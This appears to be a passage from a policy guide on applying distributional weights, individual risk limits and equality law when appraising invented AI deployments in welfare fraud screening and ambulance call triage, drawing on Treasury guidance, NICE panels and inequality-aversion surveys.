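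Economists disagree about whether distributional weights belong in regulation, so an agency cannot present them as settled practice. Weights also do not reliably favour the policies their supporters would like. They hardly changed the conclusion on the heat rule, made the talc rule harder to justify for consumers, and could count against bus lanes.

The complaint that agencies lack the skills is weaker than it was in 2023. Acland had to combine several thousand weather files to find out which states are hottest, and did not know the programming language needed. ChatGPT wrote the program in a few hours of trial and error. Such software can make it easier to match people to incomes, but it cannot supply missing evidence on who finally pays. That depends on how much of a cost or benefit passes into prices, wages and rents, and the transport review found too little research to estimate this.

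## Reaching a verdict and showing the working

Agencies have seldom used distributional weights, so an assessor has few precedents to follow when the tests give different results, as they do for both invented deployments. The table uses an elasticity of 1.3 and assumes 2 million honest claimants.

| Test | Fraud screening | Emergency-call triage |
|---|---|---|
| Potential compensation | Passes by $50m | Passes, with 10 fewer deaths a year |
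| Equity weights | Fails by $251m | Barely passes, by the equivalent of 1.9 deaths |
| Equity and prioritarian weights combined | Fails by $249m | Passes, if the callers were no worse off beforehand |
| Weights for lifetime health | Does not apply | Fails if inequality aversion is above 3.3 |
| Individual risk limit | Fails an invented limit of 1 in 1,000 on going months without payment (the risk is 1 in 200) | Fails the UK limit of 1 in 10,000 (the risk is 1 in 5,000) |
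| Comparing individual complaints | Fails: an honest claimant expects to lose $75, a taxpayer gains $20 | Fails: a caller's added risk is 67 times anyone else's reduction |
| Paying the losers | Passes if administration costs less than $50m | Impossible for deaths |

The reasons the test results differ are more useful than a count of passes and failures, because some of the tests share assumptions. Both weighted results for fraud screening depend on the claimants' low income, so they are close to one piece of evidence. The compensation test gives a different result for fraud screening because it assumes a dollar is worth the same to everyone, which the evidence on elasticity contradicts. In triage, the tests differ on whether a service may raise one group's risk of death to save more lives elsewhere, and no data on wages or taxes can settle that.

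When the tests disagree, the assessor should first rule out a mistake, such as applying equity weights to a single value of life, which would turn triage's narrow pass into a failure by a wide margin. The assessor should then look for a design that passes more of the tests. If none exists, the official who signs the decision has to choose between the tests and explain why.

### Matching the test to the harm

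Equity weights suit financial losses that the deployer can repay, because the harm of losing a dollar depends mostly on how much money the person has. Repaying the loss is better still, if the refund arrives before the person needs the money for expenses such as rent. An eviction or a breakdown caused by the missing money is a separate harm that a refund does not undo.

For death or injury, the assessor should apply the individual risk limit first, because nobody can compensate the dead. Among designs that meet the limit, the assessor can compare deaths prevented with deaths caused, counting every life equally. HM Treasury warns that its average value for a prevented fatality is not intended for emergencies or rescues. An ambulance service might still use it, with caution, to choose between systems in advance, but a dispatcher should not use it to decide which caller gets the ambulance.

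The weight given to the loss of a legal right, such as a benefit payment or freedom from arrest without good grounds, should not depend on income. An equity weight would give a wrongly arrested surgeon less protection than a wrongly arrested cleaner. Total costs and benefits are also a poor guide, since no amount of money recovered could have made the Robodebt demands lawful. The assessor should first check that the decision is lawful and that people get notice, see the evidence and can appeal, then limit the rate of wrongful decisions, and only after that weigh the financial costs and benefits.

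If AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to pay compensation. Limits on individual risk still apply, and a 1% annual chance of extinction is 100 times the UK limit on the risk of death for members of the public. Break-even calculations like Bostrom's can show who would gain from an earlier launch of superintelligence, but they cannot replace consent or guarantee that the old, sick and poor would share the benefits.

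### Changing the deployment

Suppose the welfare agency has staff check every flagged claim before it stops a payment or raises a debt. The checks cost taxpayers $40m a year, which reduces their gain to $160m. The claimants' loss falls from $150m to $15m, and no more fraud gets through. Suppose also that the ambulance service hires extra operators for callers the system understands badly, instead of sending those callers to dispatchers who are already busy. The deaths the system causes fall from 20 to 2 a year, and the deaths it prevents fall only from 30 to 29.

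| Test | Fraud screening with a human check | Triage with human operators |
|---|---|---|
| Potential compensation | Passes by $145m | Passes, with 27 fewer deaths a year |
| Equity weights | Passes by about $57.5m | Passes by the equivalent of 23 deaths |
| Weights for lifetime health | Does not apply | Passes unless inequality aversion is above 22 |
| Individual risk limit | Passes if long gaps in payment fall in proportion to the loss (to 1 in 2,000) | Passes, at 1 in 50,000 |
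| Comparing individual complaints | Fails: losing $7.50 matters about twice as much to a claimant as gaining $16 does to a taxpayer | Fails: a caller's added risk is 7 times anyone else's reduction |

The human check costs $40m and saves claimants $135m, so it improves the unweighted total too. Under Treasury guidance, officials should weigh the cost of such precautions against the losses they prevent, and the template for presenting results has rows for a less and a more ambitious version of the preferred option.

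The weighted result for fraud screening now holds for any elasticity below about 2.15. That covers every official value in use, but at 2.2, the British estimate from insurance, the system would fail by about $3m. The result also depends on how the remaining $15m in losses is spread among claimants. If 1,000 claimants each lost $15,000 of their $20,000 income, the margin would shrink from $57.5m to about $10m. The agency could mostly solve this problem by repaying those claimants automatically, at a cost of $1.50 per taxpayer plus administration.

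In triage, the operators save a net 17 more lives a year than the original design. At $10m per death prevented, they are worth hiring if they cost less than $170m a year. The callers' added risk of 1 in 50,000 is a fifth of the UK limit but 20 times the level that the Health and Safety Executive calls broadly acceptable, so the service would have to reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable. Preventing the last two deaths is worth $20m a year at the same value, but the service could not refuse a precaution merely because it cost slightly more.

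The system passes only on the risk it adds. The total risk, including the 12 callers a year whom dispatchers' mistakes would have killed anyway, is 14 in 100,000, or about 1 in 7,100, which is still over the limit. If better operators also prevented three of those 12 deaths, callers would be safer than before the system, and neither the limit on added risk nor the comparison of complaints would count against it.

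### Who should choose the weights?

Analysts know the evidence on how much an extra dollar is worth at different incomes, but that does not entitle them to decide how much priority poorer people should get. Ministers have that authority, but they also have a motive to pick whichever weight favours a project they like. The people affected know most about the harm, but claimants and taxpayers would choose different weights. The Treasury publishes one elasticity for all departments and leaves decision makers to balance the weighted result against everything else. Viscusi objected that the 2023 US weights did not reflect society's preferences.

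Researchers have tried to measure those preferences, mostly for health. In *Public preferences for reducing health inequality in the US*, Shimamoto, Doran and Cookson (2026) asked Americans to choose between two programmes seven times. One always gave the richest fifth of people seven more healthy years and the poorest fifth three. The other gave the richest fifth three years and the poorest fifth a number of years that fell from eight in the first question to two in the last. The point at which someone switches programmes shows how much total health they would give up for a more equal result.

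About two thirds of respondents would give up some total health to reduce health inequality. The median respondent valued a healthy year for the poorest fifth six to seven times as highly as one for the richest fifth. Robson, Asaria and colleagues (2016) had found the same ratio in *Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England*.

These figures need careful handling. Shimamoto and colleagues dropped more than half of their 965 respondents because the answers were inconsistent. Of the 440 who remained, 286 chose the same programme all seven times, which may reflect strong views or rushed answers. Among the 104 who took longest, the median weight on the poorest fifth was only 2.6. Results also vary between studies. *How averse are the UK general public to inequalities in health*, a review of 15 British studies, found that eight showed an aversion to inequality, two showed none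 and five were mixed. The weights ranged from 1 to about 166, and one study's range had no upper limit.

Such differences can reverse a decision. England screens for abdominal aortic aneurysm, a dangerous swelling of the body's main artery. *Population Health and Health Inequality Impacts of the National Abdominal Aortic Aneurysm Screening Programme* found that the screening improves health overall but widens inequality. By its analysis, that trade is acceptable at an inequality aversion of 3.5, the most recent English estimate, but not above 10. It would therefore be unacceptable at 10.95, the median in Robson and colleagues' survey.

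The verdict on the original triage system is less sensitive to this choice. The system fails at 10.95, 9.1 (the American median) and 4.45 (the median among the slowest respondents), while the version with human operators passes at all three. The comparison is loose because the surveys asked about rich and poor people, and the badly understood callers may be either. People tend to be less averse to health inequality when they do not know which group is poorer.

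Small panels that meet several times can explain their reasons. NICE, which recommends treatments for England's health service, has convened several such panels. Most of the 28 members of the panel described in NICE (2022) supported reducing health inequality even if total health fell somewhat. They wanted case-by-case decisions and were uneasy about giving priority based on characteristics such as ethnicity alone. Even when a decision favoured the whole population, they wanted disadvantaged groups to lose no life years. The original triage system would not meet that condition if the callers were disadvantaged. An earlier panel, in 2006, split almost evenly over whether to put the most disadvantaged or the whole population first.

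In 2025, a 30-member panel considered NICE's extra weights for severe illness. According to NICE, many members accepted the principle but found the multipliers of 1.2 and 1.7 arbitrary. Most opposed extra weight for disadvantaged groups, though a few younger members from ethnic minorities strongly supported it. Views shifted when members learned that the health service pays for new treatments partly by giving up other care. This suggests that a survey will overstate support for a weight if it doesn't mention the patients who lose care.

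NICE's *Health inequalities modular update consultation* (2025) explains that NICE does not fix weights for social groups because the causes of inequality and the strength of the evidence differ too much between treatments, and because further research might never produce a definitive set. Companies can submit results for each of five levels of neighbourhood deprivation, and NICE's *Support document* requires these results to be unweighted. A committee can then accept a higher cost per healthy year for a treatment that substantially reduces inequality, or a lower one for a treatment that increases it.

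One respondent to the consultation called this implicit weighting. If a committee accepts £36,000 per healthy year instead of £30,000, it values the health gain 1.2 times as highly, though nobody has published a weight. NICE replied that the adjustment is not like a fixed weight because it varies from case to case. That variation makes it hard for outsiders to check whether two committees would treat the same inequality alike. NICE's *Monitoring and implementation of the health inequalities modular update* (2026) reports only two cases in the first 14 months. One committee said that a cervical cancer drug's potential to reduce inequality could count in its favour, and another found that a drug for biliary tract cancer would have a negligible effect.

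The evidence supports using panels to find out which outcomes people consider unacceptable, and surveys to test whether a verdict holds across a wide range of weights, but neither is precise enough to set the weight. An agency can publish its elasticity before it sees any results, ask the people affected whether the list of harms is complete, and have a named minister or official justify any extra priority.

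### Weights based on race or sex

An assessor may want to weight by race or sex because an AI system's error rates differ between those groups, as they did in the tests of police face recognition. The law treats this very differently from weighting by income.

In the United States, courts apply strict scrutiny when a government classifies people by race, which requires a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule. They apply a looser standard, intermediate scrutiny, to classification by sex. *Identities are not Interchangeable* (2025) points out that the same fairness method may therefore be lawful for sex but unlawful for race. Courts review rules based on income much less strictly.

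In 2021, a divided federal appeals court ruled in *Vitolo, et al. v. Guzman* that the government could not give applicants priority based on race or sex when distributing nearly $29bn in pandemic relief to restaurants. According to ABA Journal's *US can't consider race or sex in distributing pandemic funds to restaurants*, Thapar, who wrote the court's opinion, suggested giving priority to owners who had been unable to get credit, or to small businesses that had received no relief. The dissenting judge objected that the Supreme Court had long allowed racial classifications to remedy past discrimination. The case concerned who received money rather than how an appraisal weighted benefits, but an agency that weighted benefits by race could expect a similar challenge.

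Britain's Equality Act covers public services and functions, including policing. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) lists its nine protected characteristics, which include race, sex, disability and age but not income. The Act prohibits direct discrimination, or treating someone worse because of such a characteristic, and indirect discrimination, or applying a general rule that puts a protected group at an unjustified disadvantage. It also requires public bodies to consider how to advance equality, and the Treasury tells officials to show a proposal's effects on protected groups. An official can therefore report that a face-recognition system harms Black women most, but needs legal advice before giving their losses a larger weight.

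European law leaves more room for correcting bias, though its limits are unclear. The European Convention on Human Rights lists property among the prohibited grounds of discrimination, alongside race and sex. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that the ban on indirect discrimination gives no clear rule. Ruohonen (2024), in *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations*, concludes from a set of scenarios that a provider can lawfully correct discriminatory bias in an AI system, but that some methods would be illegal. According to *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025), an algorithm that favours a disadvantaged group would probably be illegal in the United States and easier to justify in the EU.

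The triage service can avoid much of the legal risk by sending a call to a human whenever the software is unsure what the caller said, whatever the caller's ethnicity. This also protects people whom a weight by ethnic group would miss, such as a caller whose speech is slurred after a stroke.

### What a reviewer should look for

Most errors in a weighted analysis leave traces in the documents.

| Error | How it shows | What to ask for |
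|---|---|---|
| An average hides concentrated harm | One loss per person or one error rate for a whole group | The spread of losses, including the worst-hit tenth |
| Someone chose the elasticity after seeing the result | One value with no date or reason, or a different value from the agency's other appraisals | The switching value, and a dated record of the choice |
| The analysis adjusts life values for income twice | A single value per death and an equity weight on the same line | A calculation that uses only one of them |
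| Income stands in for a harm to health | Income bands in a table of deaths or injuries | A breakdown by what causes the harm, such as speech or illness |
| Wrongly stopped payments cancel out | No net cost for underpayments | Claimants' losses on a separate line |
| The redesign is missing | Only "deploy" and "do not deploy" | At least one version with added safeguards |

Concentration is the easiest of these to miss because a document can leave it out and still have every figure correct. A summary with one total and one weight would show the claimants' loss as $369m however unevenly it was spread among them.

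Choosing the elasticity late matters most when the verdict is close, as it was for the fraud screener that wrongly flagged only 30,000 people. A reviewer who finds an elasticity of 1.3 in the final version and 1.4 in an earlier draft should ask why it changed. There may be a good reason, such as new official guidance.

Even with the right kind of measure, weights based on health can vary widely. *The Apparent Discrepancy Between Social Inequality in Disability-Free and Quality-Adjusted Life Expectancy* reports weights for the most deprived group in England under several health measures. With an inequality aversion of 10, the weight was 4.79 on a detailed quality-of-life questionnaire and 21.69 on a simple split between good health and everything else. At an aversion of 1, the measures gave similar weights. Reviewers therefore have most reason to doubt weights that combine a yes-or-no health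 measure with a high aversion.

The stopped payments follow from ordinary accounting. Treasury guidance treats money lost to fraud as a real loss to society, but an underpayment as a transfer from the claimant to the government. In an unweighted total, $1,000 saved from a fraudster therefore counts in full, while $1,000 wrongly withheld from an honest claimant cancels out, leaving only the cost of correcting the mistake. With weights at 1.3, the same wrongful transfer from a typical claimant to a typical taxpayer counts as a net loss of about $1,870.
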